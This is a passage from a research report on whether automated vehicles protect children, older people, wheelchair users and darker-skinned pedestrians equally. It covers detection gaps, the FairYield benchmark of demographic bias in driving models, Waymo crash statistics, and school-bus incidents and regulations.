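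Dark clothing can affect lidar too. *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports holes in the lidar image where people near a robot wore much darker clothes, and in one case the sensor picked up only a reflective vest. This was an incidental observation with one sensor, and the crash in Tempe is a counterexample. The woman wore a dark coat, yet the lidar detected her roughly 100 metres away, 5.2 seconds before impact. She becomes visible in the forward camera recordings only about two seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

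The radar had detected her even earlier. None of the studies described here compares how well radar detects different groups of pedestrians, so radar's effect on the gaps is unknown.

Thermal cameras record body heat, so they don't depend on street lighting or the colour of a coat. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) argues that automatic braking needs them because today's combination of camera and radar fails at night, though its team was developing such a product with a windscreen manufacturer.

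But thermal images don't remove the difficulty of detecting small people. In *LTV-YOLO*, Jirjees, Ikram and colleagues (2026) tested four standard detectors on thermal images. All four scored between 96% and 99% on two general collections but only 81% to 85% on the team's own collection of young and small pedestrians. A detector the team designed for small figures scored 91%. These scores are average precision, not miss rates. The collections also differ in other ways, so size may not explain the whole drop.

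Thermal cameras also produce new false alarms, because sun-warmed asphalt, hot engines and reflections from metal can all look like people. Jirjees and colleagues report that adding artificial hot spots and reflections to their training images reduced false detections. Without such a fix, engineers might have to raise the confidence threshold or wait for more frames, and either change would make the system miss some faint or small figures.

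Combining sensors (fusion) helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons. *Hybrid Attention for Robust RGB-T Pedestrian Detection in Real-World Conditions* (2024) blacked out either the colour image or the thermal image, and its combined detector still outperformed detectors built for a single sensor. Fusion should therefore help people in dark clothes at night, since darkness affects the camera but not the lidar or thermal sensor. It should help less with a child behind a parked car, because the car blocks all three sensors and the child appears small to each.

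### Weighting misses by danger

An ordinary miss rate counts a child directly ahead the same as an adult on the far pavement. Several newer metrics weight each miss by how dangerous it is. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use the hardest braking that a missed object would have demanded while it was being missed. For a stationary object at distance $d$, a car travelling at speed $v$ and a reaction time $t$, this is

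$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(d - v t)}$$

In the example above, the car would need to brake at 4.9 metres per second squared to avoid the child when the child first appears. The braking needed rises to 6.6 after three missed frames and 7.5 after four, by which time the car can no longer stop in time. Kaul and colleagues class anything above 4 as critical and anything above 6 as imminent danger.

On one set of driving scenes, between 70% and 84% of the cars and trucks that Kaul and colleagues' detectors missed would have needed only gentle braking, with a value below 2. A raw miss count therefore includes many harmless errors. But their braking metric also produces false alarms, because it ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical were outside the test car's path, typically by more than 20 metres. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the metric to find cases worth examining,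 not to certify a system as safe.

Danger to pedestrians is harder to score because they can turn or stop almost instantly. The usual measure, time to collision, divides the distance to an object by the speed at which the gap is closing. It can miss a person not yet on a collision course, such as a child waiting at the kerb. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested time to collision on simulated crashes and found that it flagged only 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical.

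Their own metric flagged 45%. It marks everywhere a pedestrian could reach in the next few moments, moving at up to 2.8 metres per second, and checks whether the car could be there too. It also counts anyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance. The labels came from rules about possible movement, some similar to the metric's own, so the comparison may make the metric look better than it is. A running child can exceed 2.8 metres per second, which is a fast walk or slow jog.

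Other metrics also consider how much harm a collision would do. *EPSM* (2025) weights a miss by both its danger and the severity of the possible collision. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) combines speed, distance, size and potential damage into one score. Severity matters for older people, who are more likely to die from a given impact. But a single score can hide a gap between groups just as an average can, so an auditor would have to calculate it for each group. Kaul and colleagues scored no pedestrians, and Gamerdinger and colleagues scored them all as one class.

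### Detected, but not as a pedestrian

None of these calculations would have predicted the death in Tempe if they had counted only whether the system found an object. The system tracked the woman until impact, so its miss rate was close to zero by that standard, but 100% if a miss means failing to label a pedestrian as a pedestrian. The error came from the system's design, so more frames could not have corrected it.

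The NTSB's timeline also shows how a wrong label led to a dangerous plan. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software labelled her an unknown object partly in the car's lane, treated her as stationary, and planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking from left to right, towards the path the car would have taken, and three tenths of a second later the plan was no longer possible.

Even then, the outcome depended on how the car braked. Police found that it could slow at 0.92 g on that road, about 9 metres per second squared, but Uber's system limited braking to 7 and delayed it by a second. The car was about 22 metres from her. If it had braked as hard as it could, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take effect, it would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39.

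Poor lighting doesn't explain the failure. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away, though he presumably knew where to look. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. At 45 mph, the car would then have been about 80 metres from her, far more than it needed to stop. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible given how early the sensors detected her.

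### Which links researchers have measured

Researchers have measured miss rates in single images for several groups. Evidence on how a run of misses leads to late braking and a collision comes mostly from simulations, many of which model one car following another. None of the studies described here measured whether detectors miss children for longer runs of frames than adults, or how much closer a car gets to a child than to an adult before it begins to brake. Nor did any test whether vehicles with larger miss-rate gaps injure more people in the groups they miss more often. The 20-point gap in miss rates between children and adults is therefore compatible with a large difference in injuries or almost none.

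There is also some evidence that perception isn't the main source of risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calculated that errors in deciding how to drive affect the chance of an accident far more than errors in perception do. But its model assumed that perception rarely fails. That may be reasonable for an average road user, but it wouldn't be for any group that a car's detector often misses.

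## Can driving models copy human bias about whom to stop for?

Even if a perception system detected every pedestrian equally well, the car would still have to decide when to stop for them. In the classical design, the planning software works from each person's position, speed and object class, so it cannot treat two people differently because of their skin or clothes. A general-purpose AI model could, because the written scene description given to a large language model, or the camera image given to a vision-language model, can include signs of a person's sex, race, age or disability.

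Developers use these models because they can apply general knowledge to situations that nobody programmed for. But that knowledge comes from human writing and pictures, which contain stereotypes. Other driving models learn by imitating human drivers, and in the crosswalk experiment by Goddard and colleagues, drivers stopped less readily for Black men.

### The two FairYield tests

*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* describes FairYield, a benchmark that Irem Yoldas and colleagues at King's College London built to look for such bias in general-purpose models. They started with 23,812 images of street scenes, each with only one labelled pedestrian so that nobody else's appearance could affect a model's answer.

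The "all else being equal" test is for language models, which read text:

1. The researchers picked 3,346 images in which the pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen-3-VL, described each scene in at most five sentences.
3. The researchers deleted any mention of gender and dropped descriptions that implied the driver had to stop, which left 3,157.
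4. They added a phrase about the pedestrian, such as "wheelchair user", and asked each language model whether the car should stop.

They repeated the last step with labels for gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone and wealth, and with combinations such as gender and age. This produced about 584,000 scenarios. Only the labels in the description changed, so any difference in a model's answers comes from them.

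Photographs are harder to match, because no collection shows the same street in the same conditions with only the pedestrian changed. For vision-language models, the team therefore used a "self-consistency" test on all 23,812 images. They first asked the model whether the pedestrian intended to cross, and whether the car had to stop for them to cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked separately whether the car should stop. A consistent model would always say yes, whoever was crossing. They also asked the model to guess the pedestrian's gender, skin tone and other traits, and compared its stopping decisions across those guesses.

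### What the language models did

Three of the four language models stopped nearly every time for most groups. The fourth, Qwen-3 (8 billion parameters), had a median stop rate of about 70% across all the labels. It stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female and 92% of those whose gender was not indicated, with men in between. It stopped for only 10% of people described as paralysed. Stopping was presumably right in nearly every scenario, since the team had chosen people who were close by and about to cross.

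All four models stopped less often for people described as paralysed, though for Llama-3.1 the rate fell only to 95%, compared with at least 99.6% for every other disability label. The label conflicts with a description of someone walking into the road, so a model may infer that the person isn't about to cross. That would be poor reasoning rather than prejudice, but it would be just as dangerous for the pedestrian. It also can't explain why Qwen-3 stopped less often for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD, since neither affects whether someone can walk. Simply adding a phrase about disability doesn't explain the drop either, because Qwen-3 stopped most often for people labelled "nondisabled", "normal" or "able-bodied", or whose disability status was unclear.

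Some of the other differences are statistically significant but tiny. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men. GPT-4o, the only large model in the test, stopped slightly more often for Jewish pedestrians than for Muslim, Christian or Sikh ones. Its significant differences were typically about half a percentage point, or about 16 of 3,157 scenarios. Some of the images come from video, so several scenarios may describe the same person a moment apart, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

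The size of the larger gaps depends partly on how the team turned probabilities into decisions. They took whichever answer, yes or no, had the higher probability. If a label lowered the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49% in every scenario, the stop rate would fall from 100% to 0%. An engineer could instead make the car stop whenever "yes" had a probability above 10%, and the gaps might shrink or move to other groups.

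### What the vision models did

The vision-language models did badly for everyone. The table shows each model's median stop rate and one of its notable differences.

| Model | Median stop rate | Stop rate by the model's own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | Women 35%, men 28% |
| SPHINX | 15% | Black 20%, White 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | "Fair white" skin 7%, dark skin 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | "Indian" 50%, most other ethnicities below 4% |

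These rates cover only images that the model had already classified as requiring the car to stop. LLaVA-NeXT still typically output a decision not to stop for 99% of them. A car that followed these decisions would endanger every pedestrian, so no developer could put it on the road, regardless of its biases.

The differences between groups are also hard to interpret because the test measures only association. A pedestrian in deep shadow may look darker-skinned to the model and also be harder to see, so the model might fail to stop because of the shadow. Guesses about ethnicity could likewise be a proxy for location. One of the image collections, nuImages, covers Boston and Singapore, and a model that identifies more pedestrians as "Southeast Asian" in Singapore may be responding to the city's streets or left-hand traffic. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that scene context can influence this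 test and consider it less robust than the one with text.

Researchers can match images more closely by changing only the faces in real photographs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* and still found demographic differences in five models' answers. But their tasks included recommending salaries, and the differences varied a lot from task to task, so the results don't show how a model would treat somebody at a crossing.

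### Did the models copy people?

The word "inherit" in the FairYield paper's title claims more than the paper's evidence supports. FairYield points out that Qwen-2.5-VL favoured lighter-skinned pedestrians, as American drivers have done in experiments. But the pattern was uneven, since the model stopped more often for "brown" skin than for "medium". Another model, SPHINX, stopped twice as often for people it took to be Black as for people it took to be White. The results for gender were also inconsistent, with Qwen-3 stopping less for women and its vision-language relative, Qwen-3-VL, stopping more for them.

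The models may have responded to disability in the opposite way to human drivers. NITC, a transport research centre at Portland State University, mentions an experiment in which drivers yielded sooner to pedestrians who carried canes. The model results are therefore good evidence that irrelevant traits can change a general model's decision, but poor evidence that the model learned the pattern from human drivers.

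A text label also differs from a visible trait. A camera can't record that a pedestrian is Christian or has ADHD, and a car has no reason to give a model such a label. Gender is more likely to appear in a model's input. When Qwen-3-VL wrote the scene descriptions, it included the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being instructed to.

Yoldas and colleagues suggest filtering out such words, since on average the models stopped more often without demographic information. This wouldn't always help, as Mistral stopped less often when the description left out gender. Some traits should also affect how a car drives, and a filter that hid age would prevent a car from giving a child more room. *VLM-VPI* (2026), which proposes a vision-language system for dealing with pedestrians, notes that children behave less predictably and accept shorter gaps in traffic, while older adults walk more slowly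 and take longer to decide. It argues that existing systems wrongly keep the same safety margins regardless of age.

Most of the models in FairYield had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, partly because larger ones are hard to run inside a car. All came out in 2025 or earlier. FairYield tested them with yes-or-no questions, without examples or further training for driving. A newer model trained to drive might have smaller or different biases.

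### Learning from human drivers

A car can acquire human bias more directly through imitation. In the simplest form of imitation, a model learns to predict a human driver's next action from what the car's sensors recorded. Suppose that, in otherwise identical situations, the recorded drivers stopped for 60% of pedestrians in one group and 40% in another. If the model can tell the groups apart and acts in proportion to its training data, it will copy those rates. If it instead always takes the most likely action, it will stop for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. A real network may never learn to distinguish the groups, because distance and speed predict stopping much better.

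*From Learning to Relearning* (2021) raised the concern that robots that learn to move among people could copy human bias, and UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias* (2025) describes a team studying the same concern in cars. Neither shows that a driving model has learned to yield less to a particular group.

Tesla has shown that a car can pick up other bad habits this way. In August 2023, Elon Musk demonstrated a version of its Full Self-Driving software that had learned from videos of Tesla drivers and had no explicit code for stopping at stop signs. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that at one junction the car only slowed and rolled over the painted line. Tesla's data suggested that just 0.5% of human drivers stop fully at these signs. According to Musk, the company had to train the system specially to obey them because regulators insisted.

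Companies can also choose which drivers their models imitate. *From Elon Musk, the book* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes a passage from Musk's biography in which an engineer explains that Tesla used only clips of people handling a situation well. Musk told the staff who graded the clips to look for what "a five-star Uber driver" would do.

This should remove reckless driving, but a bias in yielding could easily remain. A clip of a driver passing a man waiting at the kerb looks unremarkable. The bias appears only when somebody compares hundreds of such clips by the race of the person waiting. In addition, Uber's star ratings come from passengers, who have little reason to mark a driver down for not stopping for a pedestrian.

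Some imitation-trained models may respond so weakly to pedestrians that bias among pedestrians does not matter much yet. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly released driving models, five of them trained largely on recordings from real roads. They erased the pedestrian from real camera images and compared the paths each model planned with and without the person. In 787 cases, the path planned without the person would have come within a metre of them. With the person in the image, the model left at least half a metre more room in only 15 of those cases (1.9%).

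Each plan covered only 2.5 seconds from a single recorded moment, so a car running one of these models might still brake later. The team did not compare demographic groups. But a model that hardly responds to pedestrians can't respond very differently to Black and White ones, so finding equal treatment in an audit wouldn't show that the model protects either group.

Darkening the images changed the plans more than erasing the pedestrian did. In the darkened scenes, three of the six models planned to drive 12% to 37% faster and pass 24 to 47 centimetres closer to the person. The only model that also used lidar slowed down by 8%. The darkening was a filter applied to ordinary images, so real night scenes might have a different effect. If the effect is similar, the models would be copying or exaggerating one of the most dangerous features of human driving. This would harm the groups whose pedestrian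 deaths happen mostly after dark, whether or not the models can tell who belongs to them.

### What cars on the road use

Waymo uses a vision-language model in its cars. The company trained it with Google's Gemini and then on its own driving data, and its output helps to generate the car's path. For example, Waymo says that if a vehicle is burning ahead, the model could prompt the car to take another route even though the lane is clear. Waymo also says that such models are too slow for real-time control, so the car's immediate reactions depend on a faster system that combines data from its sensors. In these accounts, Waymo does not say whether the vision-language model affects yielding to pedestrians, and if it does, it is one of several influences.

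Waymo once relied heavily on data from human driving, but its cars now learn mostly from their own driverless miles and from simulation, where software rewards or penalises their actions. This gives the company more control over how the cars behave, which it hasn't always used to make them more cautious. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that Waymo set out to make its cars "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupted busy streets. One man in San Francisco told her that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it.

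Human bias could also affect a robotaxi through the traffic around it. In 2024 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler repeatedly stepped onto a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco to see whether Waymo's cars would yield (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). The cars stopped about three times in ten over more than 20 attempts, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*. Waymo told him that its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, such as forward motion, and might not stop if cars beside them don't.

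One man's experience at one crosswalk can't show differences between groups, and Waymo has changed its software since. But if human drivers in the next lane stop less often for Black pedestrians, a robotaxi that follows their behavior will do the same, even if its own model is unbiased. Looking for forward motion could also disadvantage people who start crossing slowly, including some older people and wheelchair users. Koopman suggested that the cars instead stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road in a marked crosswalk, which might encourage nearby drivers to stop too.

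## What do robotaxi crash records show for the groups at highest risk?

Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. But none of the crash studies described here breaks down the injured pedestrians by age, race or disability. There have also been too few of these crashes for even a full breakdown to show much about the smallest groups.

### Making the two counts comparable

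The crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers come from different records. A federal order from NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. Until NHTSA amended the order in June 2025, companies had to report even incidents as slight as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The figures for human drivers come from police reports, which leave out about half of all crashes and a third of those that injure someone, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

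Waymo adjusts the human crash data to make it comparable with its own. It starts with police-reported crashes in the areas where its cars operate, and keeps only those involving passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Finally, it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human count to include them.

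IIHS researchers instead kept only the company-reported crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which cut the number on public roads from 736 to about 160.

Waymo's correction makes little difference to its result for pedestrians. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian over the distance its cars have driven. Its cars had 7. Without the correction, the human figure would be about 63 (93 × 0.68), and the reduction would be 89% instead of 93%.

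A bigger gap is that Waymo can't adjust for the hours its cars drive, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison understates the cars' advantage if they drive more at night than other traffic does and overstates it if they drive less.

### Who produced the results

The most detailed peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's own researchers. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025 and found 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than the human benchmark. At Waymo's current estimate of the human rate, human drivers would have had about 19 such crashes over that distance, so a 92% reduction leaves only one or two.

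Waymo's newest figures cover nearly five times the distance, but seven crashes is still a small number, and chance alone could have made it a few higher or lower. If we treat the human figure as exact, a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 84% to 97%.

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation because so much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The IIHS study helps meet that demand, but IIHS's announcement gives no separate result for pedestrians. The study also relies on mileage figures from Waymo, because companies don't have to report how far they drive and only Waymo does.

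Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven vehicles, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This method can include every company, but it can't show whether any type of crash is rarer per mile.

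| Source | Produced by | Driverless miles | Overall result | Result for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | Waymo | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Significantly fewer injury crashes | 92% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes | 93% fewer injury crashes |
| IIHS | Research institute funded by insurers | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes | None in the announcement |
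| Jang | A single researcher | Not needed | Different mix of crash types | Pedestrians share a category with cyclists and animals |

The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

Robotaxis often crash with nobody inside to injure, which is a common objection to these studies but matters little for pedestrians, who are outside the car. About half of driverless crashes involve an empty robotaxi, and Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash causes an injury.

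### What the crash reports leave out

The federal crash reports have fields for lighting and for the most severe injury in the crash. Waymo, IIHS and Jang describe no field for a pedestrian's age, race or disability.

Each report also includes a written account of the crash, which may mention that the pedestrian was a child or used a wheelchair. But the companies write these accounts and leave out a good deal. Jang found 512 crashes where another field named a police force, and in 237 of them the written account gave no sign that the police were involved. So the lack of any mention of a wheelchair is poor evidence that the pedestrian wasn't using one.

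Companies also fill in the coded fields differently. Waymo marks its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise, a former rival, marked its own as having a remote operator. Selecting only the crashes with no operator from the 2021 to 2024 records would return 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

These gaps are frustrating because the most important comparison needs less data than it might seem. To find out whether children are safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers, an auditor can compare the number of children each injures per mile driven on the same streets at the same hours. Both would encounter the same children, so the auditor wouldn't need to estimate how far children walk, as they would when comparing children's risk with adults'.

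Somebody could probably find out the pedestrians' ages now, because police reports normally give them and there are only seven pedestrian crashes to look up. Waymo publishes the date and location of each crash and already requests police reports for the most serious ones. Disability would be harder to establish, because police often fail to record a wheelchair.

To study race, a researcher could start by matching neighbourhoods to census data. Waymo publishes its own mileage, along with human mileage and crash counts, for small areas of each city. Like the Boston streetlight study, this approach would classify places, not the people hit. Some crashes are also harder to place because the federal form had no postcode field from June to September 2025.

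Waymo's figures don't separate daylight from darkness either, although the federal form records lighting. Counting how many of the seven crashes happened in the dark would be easy, but comparing crash rates would require knowing how many miles Waymo's cars and human drivers each drove in the dark.

Jang describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that examined lighting. Under matched conditions, automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human-driven ones in most scenarios, but accidents at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times more frequent. The study covered accidents of all kinds and mixed driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, so it is weak evidence about the risk robotaxis pose to pedestrians. Still, the dawn and dusk result makes it more urgent to break down robotaxi crash records by lighting.

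### The collision near a Santa Monica school

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign. She crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front, into the path of the Waymo coming the other way. The front right of the Waymo hit her and she fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

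Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that, in the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The claim is plausible. If the car and the imagined driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, those two speeds imply that the driver starts braking about 0.3 seconds after the car, which isn't an unfair assumption about human reactions. But the post doesn't give the model's reaction time or braking force, and the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't confirm the speed at impact.

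A more serious weakness is that the comparison starts with both drivers already doing 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15 mph school zone only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes as much road as stopping completely from just under 16:

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253 \approx 15.9^2$$

By Waymo's figures, the same car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going 15 mph and had detected her at the same distance. Waymo's hypothetical human driver, also going 15 mph, would probably still have hit her, though at no more than about 11.5 mph. So the car may well have reacted better than a person would have and still have been going too fast for a street full of children.

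NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a federal investigation into the collision, focuses on whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Slowing down in case a child was hidden behind the queue would have helped, but a better detector would have made little difference if the car detected the girl as soon as she became visible.

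### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to pick up or drop off children. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses after slowing or stopping. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car that had turned across the front of a bus while students were getting off.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to an August 2025 software release. Its cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and as a result some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles and knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

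Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November and said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Yet the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo installed it.

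One later incident had a different cause, an error by a remote worker. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software then prompted the worker, in Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Two days later, another Waymo car passed a bus on a route for students with special needs.

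Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January. If that is typical of human drivers, Waymo's claim to do better than they do could be true even though its cars repeatedly put children at risk. These events do not affect the crash rates, because nobody was hurt. They are evidence of a danger to children getting on and off buses that would show up in injury counts only after a car had hit somebody.

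### How much can seven crashes show about a group?

Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had 93 pedestrian injury crashes. If a group accounts for 5% of such crashes, 4.65 of the 93 would have involved its members. For a group with a 1% share, the figure is 0.93.

If a fleet's true risk would produce $\lambda$ crashes on average over that distance, the chance that it has none is

$$P(\text{no crashes}) = e^{-\lambda}$$

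This chance falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is 3. Statisticians therefore use a "rule of three": if no events occurred, we can be 95% confident that the expected number was no more than three. The table applies the rule to groups of different sizes, assuming that Waymo's cars had injured nobody in the group.

| Group's share of pedestrian injury crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of no crashes if Waymo were only as safe as human drivers | Highest risk that no crashes would leave possible |
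|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.93 | 39% | 3.2 times the human risk |
| 2% | 1.86 | 16% | 1.6 times the human risk |
| 5% | 4.65 | 1% | 0.65 times the human risk |

A record with no injuries would therefore show that a group with a 5% share is at least a third safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers. But a single crash would raise the upper limit to just above the human risk, so the record would no longer show that the group was safer. For a group with a 1% share, even a record with no injuries couldn't rule out that Waymo's cars were three times as dangerous as human drivers. Ruling out any increase would take about 875 million miles without an injury in that group. At Waymo's recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, its cars would reach that total in about three years, or sooner if the fleet grows.

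Wheelchair users account for under 2% of pedestrian deaths, and probably a similarly small share of injuries. The crash record can't yet show whether robotaxis are safer or more dangerous for them.

Larger groups can be shown to be safer with Waymo if they have more than 14% of the injuries. The earlier threshold of about 7% was calculated by treating the 93% reduction as exact, but the seven observed crashes are compatible with a true average of up to 13.

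People aged 65 and over account for 17% of hospital admissions among injured pedestrians nationally, which is still above that threshold. If their share is similar in Waymo's cities, its cars are very likely safer for them than human drivers are. Children under 15 account for 12% of admissions, just below the threshold. But human drivers would have injured about 11 children over the same distance, so the record would still show that children are safer with Waymo if at most five of the seven crashes involved children. The girl in Santa Monica is presumably one of the seven, and it would be surprising if nearly all the others were children too. Looking up their ages would answer the question.

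It is less clear whether Black pedestrians are above the threshold. They make up nearly a fifth of pedestrian deaths nationally, which would put them above it if their share of injuries were similar where Waymo operates. However, Waymo's cars have driven 89% of their miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where Black residents are a smaller share of the population than nationally, and only 3% in Atlanta, where they are a larger share.

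The racial gap is also wider in deaths than in injuries, and the record provides almost no evidence about deaths. At national rates, human drivers would have killed fewer than one pedestrian, all races combined, over 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes.

These calculations also assume that one unchanging system drove all of Waymo's miles. Waymo pools data across software releases because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse, but the school-bus fault came from a single release that spread across the fleet within weeks. If a future release made the cars as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, it would cause at most about one injury crash with a wheelchair user every nine months at the current mileage. An analyst relying on the federal reports would know that such a crash involved a wheelchair user only if the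 company's written account mentioned the wheelchair.

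## Do current rules and crash tests cover the pedestrians at highest risk?

Current rules and crash tests only partly cover the pedestrians at highest risk. Crash records can't yet show whether robotaxis are safe for small groups such as wheelchair users, so those groups depend heavily on what regulators require before a car goes into service. The new rules for automated driving systems mostly require manufacturers to match a careful human driver and let them choose much of the evidence. Britain's draft principles name children, older people and disabled people, but set no test for any of them. The UN, American and Chinese rules do not appear to require separate results for different groups of pedestrians. The track tests for automatic braking are more exact, but their pedestrian dummies represent only an adult and a child on foot.

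### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two because countries check vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each model before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

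Neither text binds manufacturers everywhere yet. Under a United Nations notice (2026), Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. The technical regulation works more slowly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country starts its own process to bring some or all of it into national law, and gives written notice if it decides it can't.

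Both texts require the driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor them after launch. The central document is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, lists some of the car's duties. The car must detect and respond to objects relevant to its driving, must not cause a collision, and must try to reduce the severity of any it can't avoid. But the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting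 group, told the forum that both texts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

A regulation without numerical requirements can't cap the miss rate for children or the gap between groups. It could still require manufacturers to report such figures, but no such duty appears in Sidley's analysis or in the detailed comments that Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, sent to NHTSA. Under the safety-case approach, one manufacturer could present night-time detection results for wheelchair users while another left them out, and the second could still pass if the assessor didn't think to ask for them.

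The rules are more promising for groups defined by circumstance, such as pedestrians on unlit roads. A manufacturer must describe the conditions in which its system will operate, including road types, speed limits, lighting and the other road users it will encounter, so an assessor could ask for separate evidence about these pedestrians. An annex also lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals that a system may have to handle.

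In May 2026 Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). The document records no similar debate about which kinds of pedestrian a manufacturer's evidence should cover.

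### Who decides what a careful driver would do?

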